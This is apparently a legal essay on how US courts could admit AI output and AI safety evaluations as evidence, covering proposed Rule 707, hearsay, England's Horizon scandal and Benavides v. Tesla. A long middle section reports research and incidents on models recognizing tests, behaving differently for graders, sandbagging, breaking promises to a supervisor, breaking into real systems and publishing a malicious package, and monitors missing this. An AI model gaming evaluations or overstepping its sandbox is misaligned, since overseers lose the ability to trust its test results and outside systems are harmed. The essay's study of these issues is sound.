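One question is whether the system's training data represents the people in the case well enough. If a face-matching program learned mainly from photographs of young white men, its overall accuracy may be a poor guide to the reliability of a match to an elderly Black woman.

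The judge would also ask whether anyone had validated the system under conditions like those in the case. A program that works on passport photographs may fail on a dim frame shot from above. Curiel asked the same question about five- and six-person mixtures in *Ortiz*.

The note includes questions about what the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the result. Records matter because the same frame may return a different name after the vendor updates the program or adds faces to its database. And if the police saved only the top candidate, the defense cannot learn whether the second one scored almost as high.

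The note also covers independent evaluation and whether the opponent and outside evaluators can get access to the system, for example through research licenses that are available in practice. This goes further than *Anderson*, where Bove treated the developer's role in the studies as a minor point, because under the note the judge weighs independence before the jury hears the evidence. But the prosecutors' offer to give Anderson a working copy of TrueAllele would count in their favor.

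Last, the judge would consider whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the system works, including what a party would have to disclose about a human expert. The note does not mention source code, so judges would have to choose between *Pickett* and *Anderson* on whether it must be disclosed.

### Systems that nobody can explain

The note deals separately with systems whose results nobody can explain. It attributes this to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". This is misleading about most current AI, because a neural network does not rewrite its own code. Its results are unexplained because nobody can tell from its weights why it matched one face and not another.

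According to the note, the judge should find in most such cases that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent can avoid this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system, and then showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes.

This is a sensible compromise, since people relied on aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The compromise also makes the quality of the studies decisive. An expert's explanation of a method gives some basis for predicting how it will perform on an unfamiliar sample. Without that explanation, the judge can rely only on the tested range, and has more reason to insist that the tests resemble the case. A low error rate on easy photographs, for example, would not be enough to show that a program is reliable on difficult ones.

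### Where the proposal stands

Proposed Rule 707 is not law, and neither version of it, nor its note, binds judges. In May 2026 the committee agreed that the changes were large enough to require a new round of public comment. Instead of asking for one then, it decided to hear first from technical experts and practicing lawyers at its fall meeting, scheduled for October 15 in Boston.

That meeting was also to cover a draft on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. They raise a problem of authentication because a party can show the jury a video of something that never happened. Under the draft, a party with some evidence that an item was fabricated could require the party offering it to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

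Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* described the October event as an opportunity to decide whether the two rules are necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. Even if the committee revives it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. A judge can still ask the note's questions now by treating the output as expert opinion under Rule 702.

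### Hearsay and the right to confront witnesses

In 2026, law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposed treating machine statements as hearsay instead. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Judges exclude it unless an exception applies. The federal rules define a statement as something a person says, writes or does, which is why the Google Earth marker in *Lizarraga-Tirado* was not hearsay.

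If machine statements did count as hearsay, courts would exclude them by default, and the party offering the printout would need an exception. The broadest exception requires "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness", so the judge would probably ask how well the program had performed in tests. The practical difference from Rule 707 might therefore be small in a closely argued case, but it would be larger if nobody had tested the program.

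According to Furman, the committee doubted that hearsay law fits because the remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI system. But hearsay law applies to the statements of dead witnesses, who cannot be cross-examined either. A better objection is that most hearsay exceptions rest on ideas about human honesty and memory. For example, judges admit excited remarks because a startled person has had little time to invent a lie, but that reasoning does not help them judge a facial recognition match.

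Criminal defendants have also relied on their Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against them. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), a New York murder case, TrueAllele had linked John Wakefield to DNA from the crime scene, and he argued that without the source code he could not confront his real accuser. New York's highest court rejected the argument. It did not accept that the code was a witness, and Perlin had testified and been cross-examined.

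*Wakefield* helps prosecutors less if they call only a clerk, because the court in that case could point to a person who understood the program. The U.S. Supreme Court has also been strict when a human analyst does not testify. Furman recounts that in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court held that prosecutors could not have one forensic expert tell the jury what another analyst had reported about a drug test. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such a report without disclosing it. The confrontation right would not help a company or a plaintiff in a civil suit, where most disputes over AI evaluations are likely to arise.

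### England's presumption and the Post Office

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. A 1984 statute had required anyone who offered a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this requirement, partly because it thought most computer errors were either easy to notice or caused by entering wrong data. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and courts then applied to computers the older presumption that judges had developed for mechanical devices.

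In the same period the Post Office was equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the person who ran it of theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute.

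The presumption was only part of the cause. The Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office, which had failed to investigate Horizon properly and had not disclosed what it knew about the system's faults. But the presumption made those failures more damaging, because a branch manager had to produce evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that contained it. Seema Misra challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010 with the help of an expert. Judges refused her requests for more of the system's data, and she went to prison. Bove's demand in *Anderson* that the defense link a coding error to the result puts a defendant in a similar position, though he imposed it only after prosecutors had made their own case for the software.

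The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reform in January 2025, and the presumption was still in force when the call closed that April. Any replacement has to distinguish simple records from complex systems to avoid the fault of the 1984 statute, which applied to both. The American committee faced the same difficulty with its "simple scientific instruments".

### Rulings on AI output so far

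In the best-known American rulings on AI output, an expert presented the evidence, so they do not address the gap in Rule 702. The rulings do show what troubled the judges.

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a man charged with a triple murder outside a bar near Seattle wanted the jury to see a bystander's phone video that his expert had sharpened with AI software from Topaz Labs. The trial judge excluded the enhanced version under Washington's *Frye* test because forensic video specialists did not accept the method. The software had added detail that the phone never recorded, and its methods were opaque. The original video was still available, so the defense lost little by the ruling. The decision would have been harder if the original had been too blurred to use.

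In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in upstate New York, a damages expert had used Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to check his figures. He could not remember what he had typed or say what sources Copilot had drawn on. The judge himself asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a certain fund would have grown to over about 16 years. On three computers, Copilot gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The answers differ by only about 0.3 percent, but a calculation with fixed inputs has one answer. The test showed that Copilot was inconsistent, but not which answer, if any, was right. The judge held that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI before offering it, and that such evidence should face a *Frye* hearing.

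Experts have kept using chatbots. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report.

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a facial-recognition match is admissible, because police usually treat it as a lead. They show the suspect's photograph to a witness, and the jury hears the witness's identification. This can hide the program's influence, which matters because the program may have chosen an innocent person who looks very much like the culprit. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New York police used facial recognition to suggest a suspect in a New Jersey robbery, and witnesses then picked out his photograph. New Jersey's Appellate Division, the court that decided *Pickett*, ordered prosecutors to give the defense information about the system, including its error rates. It did not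 decide whether a jury could hear about the match.

### When an AI model grades the evaluation

An AI evaluation can contain output from two AI models, and the rules would treat the two outputs differently. This is an inference from the rules and the redraft, and no court has decided it.

Suppose a developer tests its chatbot on 5,000 questions about self-harm, and a second model grades each answer as safe or unsafe. If the developer offers the chatbot's answers in court, it does so to show what the chatbot wrote, not to prove that the answers are true. The main question is then whether the transcripts are authentic, which a certificate can establish. But the developer offers the grades as correct opinions about whether the answers are safe, and a psychologist who gave the same opinions would have to satisfy Rule 702.

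If an expert presents the results, the judge can examine the grader as part of the expert's method. That check is missing when the developer instead offers a table of grades through the engineer who ran the test. The engineer can swear that the script ran without errors and that the table is complete, which authenticates the grades but gives the court no reason to think they are correct.

A grader that only checks answers against a key does not raise this difficulty, and the redraft's definition of AI probably would not cover it. Evaluators who can use fixed answers therefore have less to prove in court, but many safety questions have no fixed answers.

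For an AI grader, the note's considerations suggest that the developer should have ready the grader's instructions, the transcripts, and a validation study in which clinicians graded a sample of the same kind of answers without seeing the model's grades. A study of how well the grader spots rude language would not be a substitute, just as passport photographs would not validate a match from a dim camera. If the developer also built the grader, an outside check would count for more, because one company's models may miss the same mistakes.

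Many graders also write a short explanation of each grade. A judge should be careful with these explanations, because they come from the same model and can read well without accurately describing what produced the grade. Jurors may find them persuasive, which is a reason to examine them before trial. The clinicians' sample is much better evidence because it gives the court an estimate of the grader's error rates.

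Rerunning the grader is also useful, as the judge in *Weber* found with Copilot. If 150 of the 5,000 grades change on a second run, and each answer has one correct grade, at least 150 grades across the two runs must be wrong. If none change, the grader is consistent, but its grades could still be wrong.

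## When the system under test can tell that it is being tested

A laboratory validates DNA software by running it on mixtures from known people, then assumes that the results apply to evidence from a crime. This requires the program to treat test samples the same way as real ones, a premise that nobody in the DNA cases had much reason to state. Barring fraud, the premise is safe for TrueAllele and STRmix, because the program receives a file of peak heights, and nothing in the file shows whether the DNA came from a volunteer or from a gun.

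An AI model receives much more than that. A test question may contain clues that it is a test, such as invented names, a tidy puzzle or a convenient opportunity to misbehave, and the model may have read about such tests in its training data. During training, developers also adjust the model toward whatever a grader scores highly, so it may learn to produce what seems likely to score well whenever a situation looks graded.

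Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It refers to a pattern in the model's answers or internal activity and implies nothing about consciousness.

### How often models recognize a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange was part of a test. A model's score for a record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. For each model, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families,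 the newest model did best.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This reasoning assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real records came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Another approach is to count how often a model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before answering. According to Li and colleagues, that rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The count misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. OpenAI has warned that reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task, which it calls "metagaming," may not stay visible as training continues.

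Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models. The classifier separated test prompts from real ones in all six, scoring above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used.

### Whether their behavior changes

A model's awareness that it is being tested does not spoil the test if the model acts the same way regardless. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published with the model in June, Anthropic wrote that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but that the company had so far seen only "modest behavioral effects".

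Even imperfect recognition could distort a score. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of test questions and mistakes 10 percent of real questions for tests. It answers harmfully 0.1 percent of the time when it classifies a question as a test, and 2 percent of the time otherwise. It will then answer harmfully 0.48 percent of the time in the test and 1.81 percent of the time in real use, nearly four times as often.

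It is hard to tell whether a real model works this way, because a model that does what its developer intends and one that does what its grader rewards give identical answers whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training.

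They trained one version of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The documents for a second version swapped the two preferences. Both versions were then given a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

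| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty therefore depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report. If the late copy had simply absorbed the invented documents better, it should also have become more responsive to the other authorities in them. In a companion experiment on harmless coding style choices, the grader's preferences influenced the model more as training went on, while the way it resolved conflicts between users, company leaders and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

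This is good evidence that training can make a model's behavior depend on what it expects a grader to reward. It is weaker evidence about commercial products, because it comes from one training run and from models that had not yet received safety training. The extra training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

### Real systems treated as a simulation

A model can also treat a real situation as a test. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In September it added a fourth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company distinguishes these incidents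 from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported, in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

The most serious of the four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly drawn that conclusion at only about 1 percent of its steps.

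Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. When researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time, as it had before. When they stated outright that the system it was contacting was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route.

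These experiments changed the company's account. In July it had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote. An expert witness who reads a transcript and testifies that a model "thought it was only a test" would be making the same inference.

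Anthropic then built a simulated version of the scenario and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, this time correctly. A plaintiff would be overstating the evidence by offering 82 percent as the rate at which Mythos 5 would attack real companies, especially because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. But the developer could not claim that the model is harmful only in simulations, because the original incidents happened on the real internet.

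### Volkswagen's defeat device

The closest legal precedent is the Volkswagen diesel case. U.S. regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software used readings such as speed and steering position to detect the test, and ran the emission controls at full strength only while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2017.

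Federal rules ban defeat devices, which are broadly elements of a car's design that sense conditions such as speed or temperature and make the emission controls less effective in normal driving. Exceptions apply, for example, if the official test substantially covers those conditions or the engine needs protection from damage. The definition depends mainly on what the design does on the road, so regulators can apply it without proving a plan to cheat, although the criminal charges against Volkswagen did require proof of intent.

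The comparison with AI fails because a model's better behavior in an evaluation need not come from an "element of design". Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that recognized the test, and an expert could find it. Training can produce the behavior in an AI model even while the developer is trying to prevent it, and no line of code contains it. The car's software also had a fixed schedule to detect, while how well a model recognizes a test varies from one test to another.

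A developer's knowledge would still matter. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results from a set of tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had opportunities for blackmail and other crimes. The model had often written that it was being tested, and Anthropic said of the model's behavior in those tests, "we do not trust it to be representative" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer that had the same evidence and still offered the score in court as proof of the model's ordinary behavior would be much closer to Volkswagen's position.

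### Whether such evaluations are inadmissible

No court appears to have decided whether evaluation awareness makes a test inadmissible, so what follows is inference. An opponent might argue:

1. A test is evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both.
2. Current models can tell the two apart.
3. A model that can tell them apart behaves differently in tests.
4. A judge therefore cannot find any evaluation reliable enough under Rule 702.

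Requiring a model to behave the same whether or not it recognizes a test is too strict. If a model completes a hacking task in a test, it can do the task, even if it recognized the test. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a model may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Courts do not require identical conditions for people either. Fingerprint examiners usually know when they are in an accuracy study, and judges have kept admitting their testimony even though PCAST urged tests that examiners cannot distinguish from casework.

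There is good general evidence that models can recognize tests, but a party should measure whether the model can recognize the specific evaluation in dispute. Li and colleagues designed their software for this kind of measurement.

The weakest step in the argument is from the model recognizing a test to the model behaving differently because of it. In *Anderson*, Bove gave little weight to coding errors that the defense had not linked to the result, and a judge who followed him might treat an opponent who cited only general research the same way. The opponent would have a stronger argument if they compared the model's failure rate in transcripts where it mentioned a test with its rate in the others. That comparison is imperfect, because the questions that look most like tests may also differ from the rest in other ways.

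A narrower objection can succeed even though the blanket conclusion does not follow. The proponent has the burden under Rule 702. If its own records show that the model recognized most of the test as a test, and nobody measured whether this affected the answers, an expert who concludes that the product is safe for ordinary customers has left the kind of gap between data and opinion that *Joiner* forbids.

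Developers' own caveats would help the opponent. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target in a new test, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards. When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that September, it cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider its findings on evaluation awareness.

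### Evidence from real use and from inside the model

A proponent could answer the objection with a test built from real usage. Testers take a real conversation, remove the last answer and have the model under test write a new one. This avoids the invented setting that can give a test away, but the earlier answers still come from another model. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained after they regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test. A developer can usually obtain these more easily than an opponent can.

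Old conversations can cover only so much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, some of which continued real internal work. The company used real sessions sparingly, partly because a new model may not act naturally in the middle of another model's work. It also conceded that flaws in its simulated computers can show a model that it is being tested.

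Monitoring after release is the closest equivalent to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. It records what the product did for actual users, so no one has to infer this from laboratory results. But it counts only the problems that the monitor detects. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A party that offers a low rate of flagged conversations as proof of safety should therefore also show how often the monitor misses known problems. Monitoring helps a person already injured only if the developer was doing it at the time and kept the records.

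For the third reply, researchers can reduce the model's internal signal associated with being tested and see whether its answers change. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing this signal shifted safety-related behavior. If the answers stayed the same, the proponent would have direct evidence against the opponent's claim that recognizing the test alters behavior.

Anthropic has also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In one scenario in the Mythos 5.1 system card, similar to the earlier hypothetical about a man who talks to a chatbot for a month, a user relied heavily on the model over months of simulated conversation. The model handled this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Although nobody had mentioned grading, the tool's output described the exchange several times as a scored exercise.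 If a defendant offered the model's good answers as evidence, a plaintiff could reply that the model gave them for a grader.

Neither side could prove much with this tool alone. The company acknowledges that the tool's descriptions can be made up, and it trusts written reasoning and follow-up questions more because researchers have more experience with them. A judge would want to know how often the tool reports a test when there is none. These methods also require a copy of the model's weights, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

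### Repeating a test

An opponent who reruns an evaluation to check it will not get exactly the same answers. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, and in a long task one early difference can change everything that follows. Testers can turn the randomness down, but then they are no longer using the settings customers had.

One of the 2026 incidents shows how misleading a single run can be. An unreleased Anthropic research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that point, with another model simulating the outside systems, the research model stopped in only about 5.5 percent of runs. At that rate, a tester would need 53 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it stop at least once. Likewise, a developer that fails to reproduce a harmful answer in ten attempts has not shown that a plaintiff's transcript of that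 answer is false.

More runs reduce this uncertainty. If the 150 runs of the simulated scenario were independent, the two newer models' rates of 31 and 33 percent each have a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points, so the results do not show which model is safer. Mythos 5's rate of 82 percent is much too far above both to be explained by chance.

Sometimes an outsider cannot run the right model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch in a separate log. A tester who did not check the log could have scored the wrong model's answers. Outsiders can also lose access abruptly. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, after a U.S. export-control directive, though Anthropic said it was working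 to restore them.

Developers also retire models for ordinary commercial reasons, and a lawsuit can outlast a product. If the developer has kept the weights, a court could order it to run the test again under supervision. If it deleted them after it should have expected a suit, the federal civil rules on lost electronic information may apply. Those rules let a judge order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavorable to the developer only if the developer meant to deprive its opponent of it. No court appears to have applied these rules to a model's weights.

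An AI grader can become unavailable in the same way. The parties could then have people regrade the saved transcripts, but they could no longer measure the original grader's error rate on new answers.

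## AI evaluations as evidence in liability suits

A lawsuit over harm from an AI system can raise four questions: whether the company knew of the risk, whether its product was defective, whether the defect caused the harm, and whether the company took reasonable care. An AI evaluation may be good evidence on one question and nearly useless on another. Suppose a tester wrote a memo warning that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal users in 3 of 10 test conversations. The memo can show that the company knew of the danger, even if the tester graded one conversation wrongly. But ten conversations are far too few to prove that the chatbot fails 30 percent of the time.

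No court appears to have sorted AI evaluations in this way, but judges have sorted tests of other automated systems. A useful recent example is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a car's driver-assistance software.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning of them and never used its emergency brakes.

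Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Beth Bloom, a federal trial judge in southern Florida, ruled on the expert evidence in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), and the jury found Tesla partly responsible that August.

The plaintiffs wanted to tell the jury about three earlier Tesla crashes. Tesla pointed out that none of those drivers had a foot on the accelerator, had hands on the wheel, or was reaching for a dropped object. Judge Bloom admitted the crashes anyway, explaining in the court's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) that the similarity required depends on the purpose of the evidence. All three drivers had been distracted, which tended to show that Tesla knew its monitoring system did not keep drivers attentive. She excluded the other accidents because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were similar enough. WSHB, a law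 firm writing from the defense side, thought this exclusion protected Tesla from the cumulative effect of many anecdotes.

Bloom compared conditions more closely when Tesla offered crash tests by its expert, Ryan Harrington. Harrington wanted to show that no 2019 car could have avoided this collision, and tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo in three phases.

| Phase | Conditions | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
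| One | Daylight, 25 miles an hour, toward the rear of a target in the same lane | Excluded |
| Two | Night, about 60 miles an hour, toward the side of a target; the driver swerved away at the end | Admitted |
| Three | Night, robot driver, the crash speed, a black 2010 Tahoe, and copies of the signs and flashing light | Admitted |

Tesla argued that the first two phases only had to be relevant, because they were not attempts to recreate the crash. Bloom called this "a distinction without a meaningful difference". A party that only wants to demonstrate a scientific principle does not have to match the accident's conditions, but Tesla wanted the jury to infer from every phase that no car could have avoided this crash. A slow daylight approach from behind did not support that inference.

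Harrington had also run the tests with the cars' driver-assistance systems off. Tesla said this matched the crash because McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, but the plaintiffs said Autopilot was still working. That dispute was for the jury to decide, so Bloom admitted the tests and planned to tell jurors that the systems had been off.

### How the purpose changes the test

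*Benavides* suggests, by inference, that an AI evaluation has to meet the least demanding standard when it is used to prove what a company knew. The plaintiff must show that the result existed before the harm, that it reached someone whose knowledge counts as the company's, and that it concerned the same kind of danger. The hearsay rule does not apply to a memo offered only to show that the company received a warning, because the memo is not being used to prove that the warning was correct. For the same reason, the grader's accuracy matters little. A test of an earlier model could be enough if both models posed the same risk.

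State law determines what a plaintiff must prove to show a defect, and Florida uses two tests. Under one, the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or reasonably foreseeable use. A failure rate is of little use under this test unless the jury knows what consumers expected. Bloom therefore admitted public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and the company's promotional videos, whether or not McGee had seen them. An AI developer's advertising could likewise set the standard a jury uses to judge its test scores.

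Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Comparing two versions of a model on the same tasks is well suited to showing this. A developer could respond, as Tesla did, by testing its rivals' products from the same date to show that none would have done better. Under Bloom's approach, the developer would need to test with conversations like the plaintiff's rather than single questions chosen because they were easy to run.

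Proving causation requires evidence about the individual. The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, relied on the log from McGee's car, which showed that Autopilot had shut itself off for inattention 23 times in three months. McGee had usually restarted it within minutes. Moore concluded that a one-week suspension after each shutoff would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that he could not know whether a suspension would have been in force on the day of the crash, and that his "empirical study" consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed that the conversations were hardly a study but admitted the opinion, because an expert does not have to be certain.

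Bloom was lenient in asking whether Moore's method was "so unreliable" that she had to exclude it. Since 2023, Rule 702 has expressly required the proponent to show that a method is more likely than not reliable. The log was much better support than the conversations.

A chatbot's equivalent of the log is the transcript of its conversation with the person. An expert could feed the conversation up to a critical point into a safer version of the chatbot many times and count how often it directed the person to seek help. This tests the next answer, but it can't show how the conversation would have gone over the following week, because the person might have replied differently to a different answer. A clinician would still have to say whether a better answer would probably have changed what the person did.

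If the issue is reasonable care, the jury must judge the company by what it knew, or should have known, at the time. Pre-release testing can support the defense even if later research exposes a flaw in the tests, as long as a careful company would have tested that way and acted on the results. But a company that found a problem and did little about it may be worse off than if it had found nothing. Tesla had recorded McGee's repeated misuse of Autopilot without significantly restricting him. Bloom let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, writing that a jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximize profit (Fortune, 2025).

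### When a developer's report counts against it

Federal Rule 801(d)(2) exempts an opponent's own statements from the hearsay rule, including statements its employees make about matters within the scope of their jobs. A plaintiff can therefore offer a developer's published test results against the developer. Courts do not usually require the speaker to have had firsthand knowledge or to qualify as an expert, on the theory that a company cannot fairly object that its own words are untrustworthy.

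The rule does not let the developer offer the same report in its own favor, which would require another hearsay exception or an expert who can defend the results. Plaintiffs' own statements can also be used against them. In the *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*, Judge Bloom refused to stop Tesla from using the plaintiffs' earlier complaints against them.

An outside evaluator's report counts as the developer's statement if the developer authorized the evaluator to speak for it or adopted the findings as its own, for example by presenting them as correct in a release report. If the developer only linked to the evaluator's report, a judge might well decide that it is not the developer's statement.

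Experts can also base opinions on a company's research. Tesla had commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 percent, thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert on autonomous systems, cited it to support her opinion that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about Autopilot's limits. Bloom admitted that opinion, which also drew on McGee's testimony and on admissions by Tesla's experts.

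Rule 702 still applies to an expert's conclusions from the company's data. Tesla's neuropsychologist, Barry Crown, had copied a description of Angulo's personality from the printout for a standard, computer-scored questionnaire. He admitted he had no other basis for it, and Bloom barred him from repeating it. An expert who recited a developer's 77 percent score without examining the tasks or the grader could face the same objection, even if the plaintiff's lawyer could read the score to the jury as the developer's own statement.

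Bloom excluded Moore's opinion that Tesla had exposed McGee to significant risk by letting him use "beta" software, because Moore had not explained what Tesla meant by the word or why such software was more dangerous. She would presumably want the same explanation from an expert who called an AI model unsafe because its developer had released it as a "preview".

### Later fixes

If a company makes its product safer after someone is hurt, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the plaintiff from using the change to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Otherwise, companies might hesitate to fix dangerous products. A judge may still admit the change for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that it was.

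Tesla recalled cars in December 2023 to update Autopilot's software. Bloom admitted evidence of the recall to show that the update had been feasible, reasoning that Tesla had put feasibility in dispute by calling its technology state of the art. But she acknowledged in a footnote that Tesla did not dispute the update's feasibility, which weakens her reason for admitting the evidence. She barred the plaintiffs from using other later changes to prove that Tesla was at fault.

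Rule 407 restricts what the jury hears more than what the judge may consider, because judges may use most inadmissible evidence when they decide whether other evidence is admissible. When Judge Bloom was deciding whether to admit Moore's opinion, Tesla argued that there was no evidence a one-week suspension would change drivers' behavior. Bloom replied that Tesla had since adopted such a policy itself.

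In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), the Tenth Circuit refused to extend Rule 407, which limits evidence of fixes made after an injury, to a stress test done after a crash. Other courts have treated investigations the same way. By that reasoning, a developer that retests the model involved in an injury and then improves it may have to produce the test results at trial, while the improvement is excluded. An evaluation that compares the old and new versions in one table contains both kinds of evidence, so a judge might admit only the old version's score.

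### Testing directed by lawyers

A company may also try to keep test results from its opponents altogether. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A separate rule protects work product, meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can obtain the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

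Neither protection applies to routine release testing, because a developer tests a model to decide whether to sell it and would do so even if nobody ever sued. Sending the results to a lawyer does not protect them.

Lawsuits over data breaches show when courts let a company withhold an investigation from the other side. After hackers broke into Capital One's systems, the bank's law firm arranged for a security company to investigate. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. Target ran two investigations after its own breach, one to understand the attack and one to help its lawyers advise it. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the material from the second.

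An AI developer that learns of a serious injury could follow Target's example, letting its engineers diagnose and fix the model while its lawyers commission separate tests. The plaintiff could still demand the engineers' results and run new tests on the same version of the model. If the developer had since deleted that version, the plaintiff would have a good argument for a substantial need to see the lawyers' results, because nobody could repeat their tests. In a federal case, a developer that deliberately used only the favorable results might have to produce the rest on the same subject if fairness required it.

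### The suits against OpenAI and other developers

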